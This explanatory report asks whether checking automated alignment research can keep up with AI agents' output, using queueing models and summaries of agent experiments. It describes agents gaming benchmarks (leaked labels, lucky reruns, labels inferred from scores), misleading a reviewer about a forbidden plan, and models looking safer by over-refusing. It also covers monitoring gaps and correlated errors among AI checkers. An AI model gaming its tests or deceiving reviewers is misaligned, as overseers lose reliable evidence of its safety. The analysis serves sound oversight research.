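# Can indirect validation keep pace with automated alignment research?

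## What indirect validation is and what the question of pace asks

Indirect validation means judging a research result by what happens when people repeat it, predict it or use it, instead of by examining the argument for it. It has become pressing in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because AI agents now do some of the research, and they work fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to inventing training methods against misbehaviours such as deception. An agent would choose a method, write the code and train a small language model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. (The 30 minutes excludes searching the literature, writing up the plan and scoring the result.) Finding out whether the same method protects a model in public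 use takes much longer. A developer has to adapt the method to a far larger model, train and release that model, and wait until people have used it in enough situations for the rarer failures to appear. A reasonable guess is that all this takes months.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent, or a team of agents, that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research with little human direction. AI companies want such agents partly because human researchers are scarce. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that roughly 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025. Agents are much easier to multiply, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues estimate in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of them working in parallel could in principle compress months of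 human research into hours. The question of pace is whether checking that research can speed up to match.

### A claim and the ways to check it

We count both output and checking in claims, where a claim is one research result that somebody could check. In an invented example, an agent is working on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user's mistaken belief. The agent trains a small model on 2,000 short conversations in which a user insists on a wrong answer and the assistant politely keeps to the right one. It then makes one claim, that the model gave way in 15 of 100 test conversations, down from 40 before training. If the agent also reports that the model's arithmetic did not get worse, that is a second claim and needs its own check.

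The obvious check is direct inspection, in which someone reads the write-up and the code and decides whether the conclusion follows. A careful reader might notice that some of the test conversations are also in the training data, or that 100 conversations are too few for the precision the agent reports. With such readers in mind, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper before training that set out the method's objective, data and settings. The system froze that text before any score came back, so that the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. But a reader can find only faults that are visible in the write-up or the code, and cannot tell from reading alone whether the effect would show up again in another model.

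One can also judge a result by its source. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of a string theory textbook, which a reader can judge by working through its claims or by considering the professors' reputation and the peer review behind it. Indirect validation adds fresh evidence about the claim itself, which neither approach supplies. It does this in three ways.

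In a replication, another team writes its own training code from the description, composes new conversations, perhaps picks a model from a different company, and checks whether the model again gives way less often. This can expose luck, bugs and effects peculiar to one model, but it requires new training runs and somebody's attention. A rerun only executes the original code on the original data. It would show whether the agent reported its numbers faithfully, but it would reuse any badly chosen test conversations.

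Prediction scoring means recording forecasts of a result before anyone knows it and grading them once the result is in. Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, gives an 80% chance that the replicating team will find a drop of at least ten percentage points. A common grading rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and this forecaster gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the drop appears and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. One score proves little, but scores over many claims show how far to trust the forecaster on claims that nobody has tested, and a forecast usually costs far less than a training run. Chen and colleagues therefore propose training forecasters so that long and expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. Somebody still has to run some of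 the experiments, because forecasts can't be graded without outcomes.

Downstream testing means finding out whether a claim holds when later work or a production model relies on it. A company might add the 2,000 conversations to the training data of its public assistant and watch whether the assistant gives in to mistaken users less often. Another researcher might build a method that works only if the sycophancy result is true, and see whether it works. Such tests come closest to showing what one wants to know, but they are slow, and their results are hard to interpret because a company changes many things between models. By the time the results arrive, somebody has already relied on the claim.

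### Why alignment depends on indirect routes

A company can check whether it has fixed sycophancy by observing its model in use, because the harm from a failed fix is tolerable. Researchers can't check for the failures that worry them most in this way. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely put a highly capable model in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does any. Researchers therefore validate indirectly, by measuring stand-ins. They test the model's honesty with prepared questions, read signals inside its network with white-box probes, and try out techniques on weaker, safer models. They also build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a particular flaw. Somebody then has to judge how much can be inferred about the model that matters from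 a good result on a stand-in.

Feedback is easier to get in capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. A team trains a model, measures it on a task, adjusts the training and tries again. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) takes the key question to be whether AI can automate alignment research as fast as capabilities research. Griffin suspects that alignment may lack tasks in which real outcomes can safely provide feedback.

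Older sciences have also relied on indirect validation, and have usually had time for it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Decades of error were tolerable in physics, but alignment researchers combine many results into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe. If that judgement is too optimistic, the error may come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

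Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large part of the field, because researchers have unusually good experimental access to the internals and behaviour of AI models and can test hypotheses at computer speed, while biologists have to wait on slower physical processes. The two views are partly compatible. Experiments on stand-ins can be quick, and replication and forecasting can help identify the sound ones. But generalising from a stand-in to a case that is too dangerous to test directly remains slow and uncertain.

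### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much a check can establish also depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. People have no trouble recognising a picture of a bus, for example, even though it is difficult to specify exactly what makes it one. The serious difficulty is with fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, where people make systematic errors of judgement.

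Wen and colleagues gave their agents the crisp problem of training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. The score ran from 0, for no improvement on the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on the correct answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, which is a much less crisp problem. No measurement can show which of two proposals is better, so the standard has to be the opinions of experienced researchers, who often disagree. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as working out which threats to worry about, is less crisp still, because people can think and argue about it but no experiment can settle it in time.

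A single piece of work can contain both crisp and fuzzy tasks. In the invented example, checking whether the rate of giving way fell from 40% to 15% is crisp, and replication can settle it. Judging whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to resist one style of pressure is fuzzy, and replication can help answer that question but not settle it.

Researchers often score crisp tasks with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items and a rule for marking them. An agent that can see its score will try one method after another and keep whatever raises it. This is called hill-climbing, and the danger is that it produces a method that works only on that test. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They concede that this made their test set more like a tuning aid, and recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Chen and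 colleagues had their agents hill-climb on three to five benchmarks at once for each misbehaviour, then checked whether improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw.

A held-out benchmark partly substitutes for a replication because it automatically tests the claim on new data. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for how a deployed model might misbehave, and that harder failures may emerge only when a model works by itself for days.

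### Speed, accuracy and timeliness

Validation capacity is the number of claims that people and machines can validate to a stated standard in a given time. The standard matters because a laboratory that can rerun 200 claims a week may replicate only five. The backlog is the set of claims that agents have produced and nobody has yet validated. If agents produce 40 new claims a week and the laboratory replicates five, the backlog grows by 35 a week.

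Automating alignment research is appealing because it would increase output, but more output also means more to check. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, said he would want AI to do 99 or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, because output would then rise ten-, a hundred- or a thousandfold. Checking is one of those tasks. If it takes a tenth of researchers' time and humans continue to do it, the same researchers could produce at most ten times as many validated claims, even if every other task became instantaneous.

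Whether capacity keeps up with production depends on speed, but a fast check can still be inaccurate. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false and a check catches 90% of the false ones, 30 still get through. More may get through if the researcher and checker make correlated errors, which are mistakes they tend to make together because they share data, methods or model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). A checker built on the same model as the researcher may pass the claims that most need catching. Another risk is circular validation, in which trust in the checker rests on the same kind of claim it is meant to check.

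A verdict is timely if it arrives before somebody has to act on it. A company might replicate 100 claims a month, but if each replication takes eight weeks, it won't have a verdict on a new claim in time for a release in six. Hiring more people lets it run more replications at once, but does little to shorten the wait for a failure that appears only after long use. A fast takeoff, in which AI capability rises by a very large amount within months or less, would make timely verdicts harder to get, because decisions would come closer together while some of the waits stayed just as long.

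No one kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can show how a backlog grows under given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments with automated researchers can supply rates and costs under known conditions, mostly for tasks with clear success criteria. Field reports and surveys are less controlled and depend on who chose to answer, but they describe AI output reaching real reviewers. For accuracy, the replication record offers failure rates and the time and money each attempt took. Forecasting studies can show how often people and models predict a result correctly, at least for the kinds of results that were eventually tested. Downstream tests come closest to real use, but they take a long time and the causes of their outcomes are hard to separate. Simulations can trace how a false result might spread through the work that builds on it, and citation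 records can show how far one actually spread in fields where research moved at human speed.

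## Theory: how a backlog of unvalidated claims grows

Let a(t) be the number of claims that agents produce per day at time t, and v(t) the number that a laboratory can validate per day. The backlog changes by a(t) − v(t) each day, and its size after a year is the sum of those daily differences, except that it can't fall below zero, because a laboratory can't use spare capacity to validate claims that agents haven't made yet.

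*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same rule to institutions such as patent offices, but counts reviewers' hours instead of items. A patent application with fifty claims and eighty references takes far longer to examine than one with three claims. Research claims also vary in how long they take to check, so v(t) depends on how much work each claim needs as well as on how many people and machines do the checking.

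### Waiting in a stable queue

If the laboratory keeps up with incoming claims, Little's law gives the average wait. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) states it as L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the queue, λ is the average arrival rate and W is the average time an item spends there. In a stable queue, items leave as fast as they arrive, so the average wait equals the average queue length divided by throughput. If 60 claims are usually waiting and the laboratory finishes five a day, a claim waits 12 days on average.

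The laboratory needs some spare capacity to keep the queue stable. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts. In this model, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor rises from 1 at 50% use to 9 at 90%, so the wait becomes nine times as long if nothing else changes. The wait grows without limit as use approaches 100%.

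Variation in how long tasks take lengthens the wait further. In one of their illustrative calculations, an AI-assisted task takes an average of 0.85 hours of human attention and a manual task takes an hour. The AI-assisted tasks still wait longer at low and moderate workloads, because an error occasionally escapes review and later requires a large repair. A laboratory that replicates claims could face similar delays if a few ambiguous results each needed a second team.

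### A worked example

Suppose that output and validation both start at 10 claims a day, that output doubles every 4 months and that validation doubles every 12. These are assumed figures. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, do put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months, but the number of research claims need not grow at the same pace. With t in months, the two rates are:

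a(t) = 10 × 2^(t/4)

v(t) = 10 × 2^(t/12)

At the end of the year, the agents produce 80 claims a day and the laboratory validates 20. Over the year, the agents have produced about 12,300 claims, and the laboratory has validated about 5,300 of them. The backlog is about 7,000 claims, which would take the laboratory about 350 days to validate at 20 a day.

Little's law doesn't apply to this queue because the queue never reaches a steady state. If the laboratory always takes the oldest claim first, the claims it finishes on the last day of the year have waited four months. A claim made that day will wait almost nine months, even though capacity continues to grow. A manager who looked only at finished claims would underestimate the wait for new claims by more than half.

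The result depends heavily on the growth rates, as changing one assumption at a time shows:

| Changed assumption | Backlog after a year | Days of work at the capacity then reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 350 |
| Output doubles every 8 months | 1,200 | 60 |
| Validation doubles every 6 months | 4,400 | 110 |
| Validation doubles every 4 months | 0 | 0 |
| Validation starts at 20 claims a day | 2,900 | 70 |
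| Work needed per claim doubles over the year | 8,600 | 860 |

A laboratory that starts with twice the capacity does much better in the first year, since no backlog forms for six months. But by the end of the second year it has about 80,000 unvalidated claims, compared with about 95,000 in the original example. Naito proves more generally that if load and capacity both grow at compound rates, load eventually exceeds capacity if and only if load grows faster. Extra capacity at the start only postpones the date. If capacity is fixed and load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years.

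Naito is writing about institutions that must accept work from anyone. An AI company can tell its own agents to produce less, but if it chooses not to, the same mathematics applies.

The last row of the table may be the most realistic of the pessimistic cases. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as agents design more elaborate experiments. If the work needed to validate each claim doubled in a year, it would cancel all the growth in capacity, and the laboratory would still be validating 10 claims a day.

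*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines verification pressure as the rate of new claims multiplied by the effort needed to check each one, divided by the capacity for checking. When the pressure is above 1, reviewers have to choose what to check. In the worked example, the pressure rises from 1 to 4 during the year.

How far the checked share then falls depends on how much of the checking can be automated at any volume. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubled with the same staff, the share would drop to 0.4. With further growth, it would approach the 0.2 that machines can check.

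### Why faster research may not mean faster projects

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, the part of a single project that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can get. Suppose validation takes 40% of a 100-day project and everything else becomes 100 times faster. The other 60 days shrink to 0.6, so the project takes 40.6 days, which is only about 2.5 times as fast. Speeding up everything else further would save at most another 0.6 days. Halving the validation time would cut the project to 20.6 days, nearly five times as fast as at the start.

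A company can partly get around this by starting new projects while it validates the old ones. This keeps its agents busy, but their output goes into the backlog.

The alternative is to take people out of the process. Pistillo and colleagues point out that under Amdahl's law each further step of automation brings a larger speed-up than the one before, so the steps that people still perform seem to delay the work more and more. They cite a report by Anthropic, an AI company, that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Competition also tempts companies to remove people, because an early lead might become permanent. Human validation is therefore most likely to be cut when the rest of the work has become fast.

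### Fast takeoff

Nobody knows whether growth will stay as moderate as in the worked example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a dispute among people who expect gradual, observable improvement, others who expect automated AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, and others who expect fundamental constraints to keep progress slow whatever AI contributes. In the rapid scenario, most of the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before outsiders see much of it.

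*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how likely AI progress is to accelerate by itself while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed. In its model, this requires AI systems both to take over more research tasks and to do their existing tasks with less computing power, and rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. The pace of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Because that pace is poorly measured, a laboratory can't plan on the assumption that a fast takeoff won't happen.

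Suppose agents' output doubles every month for six months, while the laboratory's validation capacity still doubles every 12 months. If both start at 10 claims a day, agents would produce about 27,600 claims in that time and the laboratory would validate about 2,200. Clearing the backlog would take almost five years at the capacity reached by then.

Even a laboratory with unlimited capacity would have a backlog if each validation took a fixed time. Suppose it starts validating every claim on the day the claim appears, and each validation takes two months. If output doubles every four months, about 29% of all the claims made so far will still be undergoing validation at any moment. If output doubles every month, the figure is 75%. Shorter validations would lower both percentages.

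#### The critical-period argument

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI systems have become good enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces this expectation to the "big" claim about automated alignment research. This is the claim that a lack of AI capability holds alignment research back, so productivity will rise as models become more capable and more dangerous. That leads to a critical period because, when output grows exponentially, most of it comes late. Even with the milder growth in the worked example, 57% of the first year's claims appear in the last four months.

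According to the position paper, useful progress in automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity, and structural barriers hold the work back more than any shortage of intelligence. If that is right, a more capable model might raise a(t) immediately but raise v(t) only a little. Presumably a laboratory would still have to agree on standards of evidence, find people with the authority to act on a failed replication and arrange access to production models. An organisation that started this work at the beginning of a six-month critical period might not finish before the period ended.

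The argument applies most to fuzzy tasks. Wen and colleagues' agents needed little institutional help to make progress on a well-defined, automatically scored problem, and capable agents can do some of the organising too, so I would not treat the argument as proof that automation fails. It is also a reason to build the institutions early, while their slowness does little harm.

#### Would automated science arrive in time?

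Carlsmith sees a race between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the development of more capable systems. In the other, safe access to such systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones. The danger is that the first loop accelerates rapidly while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans.

Companies need to evaluate AI work in many fields, and the methods they develop might carry over to alignment. A drug company that wants AI to do biology must be able to tell good biology from bad, and poor evaluation would also slow down capabilities research. But Carlsmith gives two reasons why this help might come too late. Companies may put most of their effort into automating AI development and turn to biology only when much of the takeoff is over. They may also reach good performance in hard-to-evaluate fields by training models on tasks with clear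 scores until the skill transfers. That could require much more powerful models, with a greater risk that the models secretly work against their developers.

Unlike human alignment research, automated alignment research could keep pace with automated capabilities research. Even so, Carlsmith thinks that trying to do a huge amount of it in a hurry during a takeoff is extremely dangerous, and puts a high value on slowing capabilities development to gain time.

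### What can happen to a backlog

A company can discard claims it has no time to validate. This does little harm when agents can produce the same result again later, but it loses true claims along with false ones. If 30% of the 7,000 claims in the worked example were false, the company would lose 4,900 true ones. Discarding is riskiest for claims that something is wrong, such as a report that a model deceives its users, because the fault remains while the report is ignored. Delay matters less for a new training method, which agents can rediscover later.

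The company can also use the claims without validating them, and it is under strong pressure to do so. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling quickly, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying the work. In this model, when verification becomes the bottleneck, firms deploy without it and hidden risks accumulate. At the same 30% error rate, using the whole backlog would mean relying on 2,100 false claims.

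The standard of review can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines a draft only if the estimated chance of an error is above a threshold, and that threshold rises as the queue lengthens, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one calculation, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as the drafts become riskier on average. The reviewer is acting rationally given these delays, but passes more drafts unread just when more of them are wrong. The numbers are illustrative and the model has not been fitted to data from any laboratory, but the incentive seems real.

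Something similar already happens in the monitoring of AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff read about 50 of them, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the material. This ratio shows how small the human share of review can become when a company relies on machines to choose what people see. It doesn't measure how many alignment results go unvalidated, because most of these transcripts contain no research claim.

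Unvalidated claims also cause a problem when many of them are used in an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues expect assessments based on AI research to draw on far more results than people could produce, and the results may share hidden assumptions. For example, if five hundred claims all depend on one faulty test, they provide much less evidence than they seem to.

#### Leaving validation to stronger models

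A more attractive option is to store the claims until a better model can validate them. Suppose a new model multiplies validation capacity by ten at the end of the first year, and both rates otherwise grow as before. It would clear the 7,000 claims in about two months. Output would overtake capacity again about eight months after the model arrived, so a laboratory would need further jumps like this to stay ahead.

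Waiting to validate a claim works if nobody needs the claim in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the similar question of when humanity can leave a challenge to an aligned superintelligence, and considers challenges that arise early, windows of opportunity that close early and time lags. All three also apply to validation. A claim about whether the next model is safe to release has to be validated before the release, so a six-month test has to start at least six months ahead.

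The claims most useful to defer can also be the hardest to defer safely. Bowkis and colleagues describe a sequence in which people and one generation of agents assess whether the next generation is safe. Once released, the new agents help assess the generation after them. If the new agents will do research, their assessors must also estimate whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the following generation. Suppose the case for trusting the new agents rests on 200 claims still in the backlog. Asking those agents to validate the 200 claims would be circular validation. They could more reasonably validate claims that played no part in the decision to trust them.

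#### Claims that go out of date

Other claims lose their value before anyone validates them. If a company replaces its model every six months, a measurement of how often the current model deceives its users loses its value within six months. In the worked example, if the laboratory validates the oldest claims first, any claim made after the tenth month would wait longer than that. The laboratory could delete such claims and report a shorter backlog, but the company would already have relied on some of them while the old model was in use.

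A claim about a training method may still hold for a new model, but it needs fresh evidence. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their methods' gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. They also note that researchers have to reselect test items as models improve and the old ones become too easy. So with each new model, some claims leave the queue and others return to it.

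### The case that validation speeds up too

The worked example assumes that validation grows more slowly than output, and this is the assumption an optimist should dispute. If agents are as good at validating research as they are at producing it, the two rates may rise together. Experiments on AI models already run at computer speed, and Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Once agents can write the code and interpret the data, replicating an experimental claim should become faster for the same reasons the original work did.

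Agents could also improve the methods of checking. Carlsmith suggests testing which kinds of AI assistance lead non-specialists to the right answer, using problems whose answers researchers know but have kept out of the assistant's training data. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in arguments and test whether the same techniques help people notice them. Automated researchers could fairly easily run thousands of such trials, which would be tedious for a human team. People might then follow the research as it came out and interrupt it only when they found a problem.

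I find this argument persuasive for experimental claims about small models. It is weaker when the delay comes from events outside the computer, as when a company has to wait for real users to encounter a rare failure, and for conceptual research, whose claims experiments can't settle.

An AI checker must also save human effort overall. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time people would need to do the work themselves. An agent that replicates a claim in ten minutes hasn't helped much if a researcher then spends two days deciding whether the replication was sound. Naito argues that when a person is accountable for the result, somebody must also verify the AI verifier. This takes up some of the capacity the verifier was supposed to free, even if nobody has to check every verdict.

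The model leaves out accuracy, so a laboratory could eliminate its backlog by approving everything. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short post about handing research over to AI, proposed giving safety researchers faulty outputs without telling them, to see whether they would catch the flaws. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its original form, but without some measurement of this kind, no one can say what a given validation rate is worth.

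How much harm a backlog can do also depends on which claims are in it. Seven thousand unvalidated variations on a training method might do no harm if the company has carefully validated the twenty results on which its safety assessment depends. But even one unvalidated claim would be serious if it were the claim that the company's monitoring can detect deception.

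## Controlled experiments with automated alignment researchers

Controlled experiments can replace some of the assumed figures in the worked example with measured ones, at least for small models. Anthropic has published two experiments in which agents worked on alignment problems that were scored automatically. A team led from Princeton University gave agents research questions that had no automatic score and asked human experts to judge the results.

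### Weak-to-strong supervision

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem by replacing the human supervisor with a weak model. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. At worst, the strong model does no better than the weak one. A good training method would get the strong model to use its existing capabilities to avoid repeating the weak model's mistakes.

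Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained by weak teacher − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75.

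In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, sharing findings and code. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. In the invented example, the humans' method would take the strong model from 60% to 64.6%, and the agents' method to 79.4%.

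Because the agents could make unlimited submissions, some of their 0.97 score may come from fitting the test. The researchers therefore tried two of the best methods on mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's unaided predictions, which are much weaker for code. A trial on one of Anthropic's production models produced no significant improvement.

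#### Scores without solutions

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. They used patterns in the mathematics and coding data that gave away the correct labels, kept the luckiest of many training runs, or worked out individual labels from the scores they received. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

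The tricks also exposed a weakness in a common safeguard, which is to test methods on data that differs from the training data. The researchers had set aside such data, such as harder coding problems, but some of the methods that exploited patterns in the training data did well on it too, presumably because it contained the same patterns. New test data can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work on it, and the person who chooses the data may not know what the shortcut is.

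Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which requires finding data, models and measures that agents can optimise without merely overfitting to them. Their experiment supports this because they put substantial effort into making all three tasks resistant to tricks, and the agents still found tricks that worked on two of them. However, one good evaluation can be used to score any number of methods. The researchers also report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them, though they give no hours. They expect harder-to-verify ideas to appear if agents are rewarded only for results.

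### Ten alignment failures

In the second, broader experiment, Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, a team of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the problem out of an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, and about 150 per failure were scored, or roughly three an hour for each team.

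For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't score well by excelling on one and ignoring the others. With three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

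This precaution was necessary. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the team had not optimised for, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. They repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. Each team's winning method improved results on its own benchmark but made almost no average difference on the others, so those gains were not proof of general resistance to jailbreaks.

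#### Tests beyond the score

Results carried over better when the agents had several benchmarks to optimise. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then picked, from the leading methods for each failure, the one that did best on that unseen benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

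They also audited the selected methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This test is cleaner because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark, but not Petri, to choose the methods.

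The audits also suggest that, past a certain point, a higher score no longer indicates a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking got 8.1, one in the middle got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7. On hidden instructions, the untrained model got 8.7, and the same three positions got 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Almost all the gain had come by the middle of the ranking. The researchers warn that eight methods are too few to tell a real plateau from slow further progress. If the plateau is real, agents competing for the top of the ranking are raising scores without making models safer.

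Another check was too coarse to detect a likely decline in instruction-following. Each method had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, to ensure that it did not make a model safer by making it less able. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method failed only if the model's score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, even though the instruction-following score fell in every case, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was significant on its own, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance.

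The agents, the reviewers of their code, and the auditor and judge in Petri were all Claude models, so they may have made correlated errors. The experiment also used some benchmarks scored by fixed rules, which avoid this problem.

#### Larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran a week-long search on each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as scored by the Petri audit. Both models improved on all ten. But because the agents were now optimising the Petri score, Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

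These runs show how much depends on anticipating how a method could score well without making the model safer. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any method that made it refuse harmless ones more often. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejections were at least partly for this reason. Without this check, the search would have picked the highest-scoring method, which got 48 on a scale where 100 would mean a complete fix. The best accepted method got 22.

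### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

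The agents had an advantage because they could learn from every result and try again, while the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score. The strict scoring made this advantage larger. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen why an idea failed might have fixed it in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues also say that their participants may not represent the strongest people in the field.

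Taking the best of about 150 scores also adds a bias, because the highest score is likely to belong to a method that was lucky as well as good. Suppose all 150 methods truly close 20% of the gap, and measurement error has a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest score would then average about 28%. If the human ideas were equally good, the best of four, roughly the number available per failure, would average about 23%. Measuring the winner again would remove this bias. The unseen benchmark and the audits partly do this, but the comparison with the humans used the original scores.

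The experiment does show that agents can supply many usable ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Human guidance also made little difference. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

Many of the 1,601 methods were alike. Of those for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. A flaw in either approach could therefore affect nearly every method for that behaviour. The similarity also helps with validation, since a careful test of one method provides some evidence about the rest.

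### Frozen write-ups and automated review

There were too many methods to expect people to inspect each one by rerunning it, so Chen and colleagues relied partly on short papers that the system froze before any score came back. Each paper had to cite at least five earlier works, and the system published it unchanged with the result.

Two AI reviewers then examined each method before training. One read the code to check that the agent had not used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The other compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out something needed to reproduce the work. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so an agent that edited it had to repeat the review.

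This procedure makes later replication easier, because the description is complete and matches what the agent ran. It doesn't show that the agent's explanation is right, since a method can work for reasons its inventor never thought of.

After the runs, an AI monitor searched the agents' complete logs for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Some cases fell into more than one category:

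| Kind of cheating | Cases |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Building training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
| Misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan | 8 |

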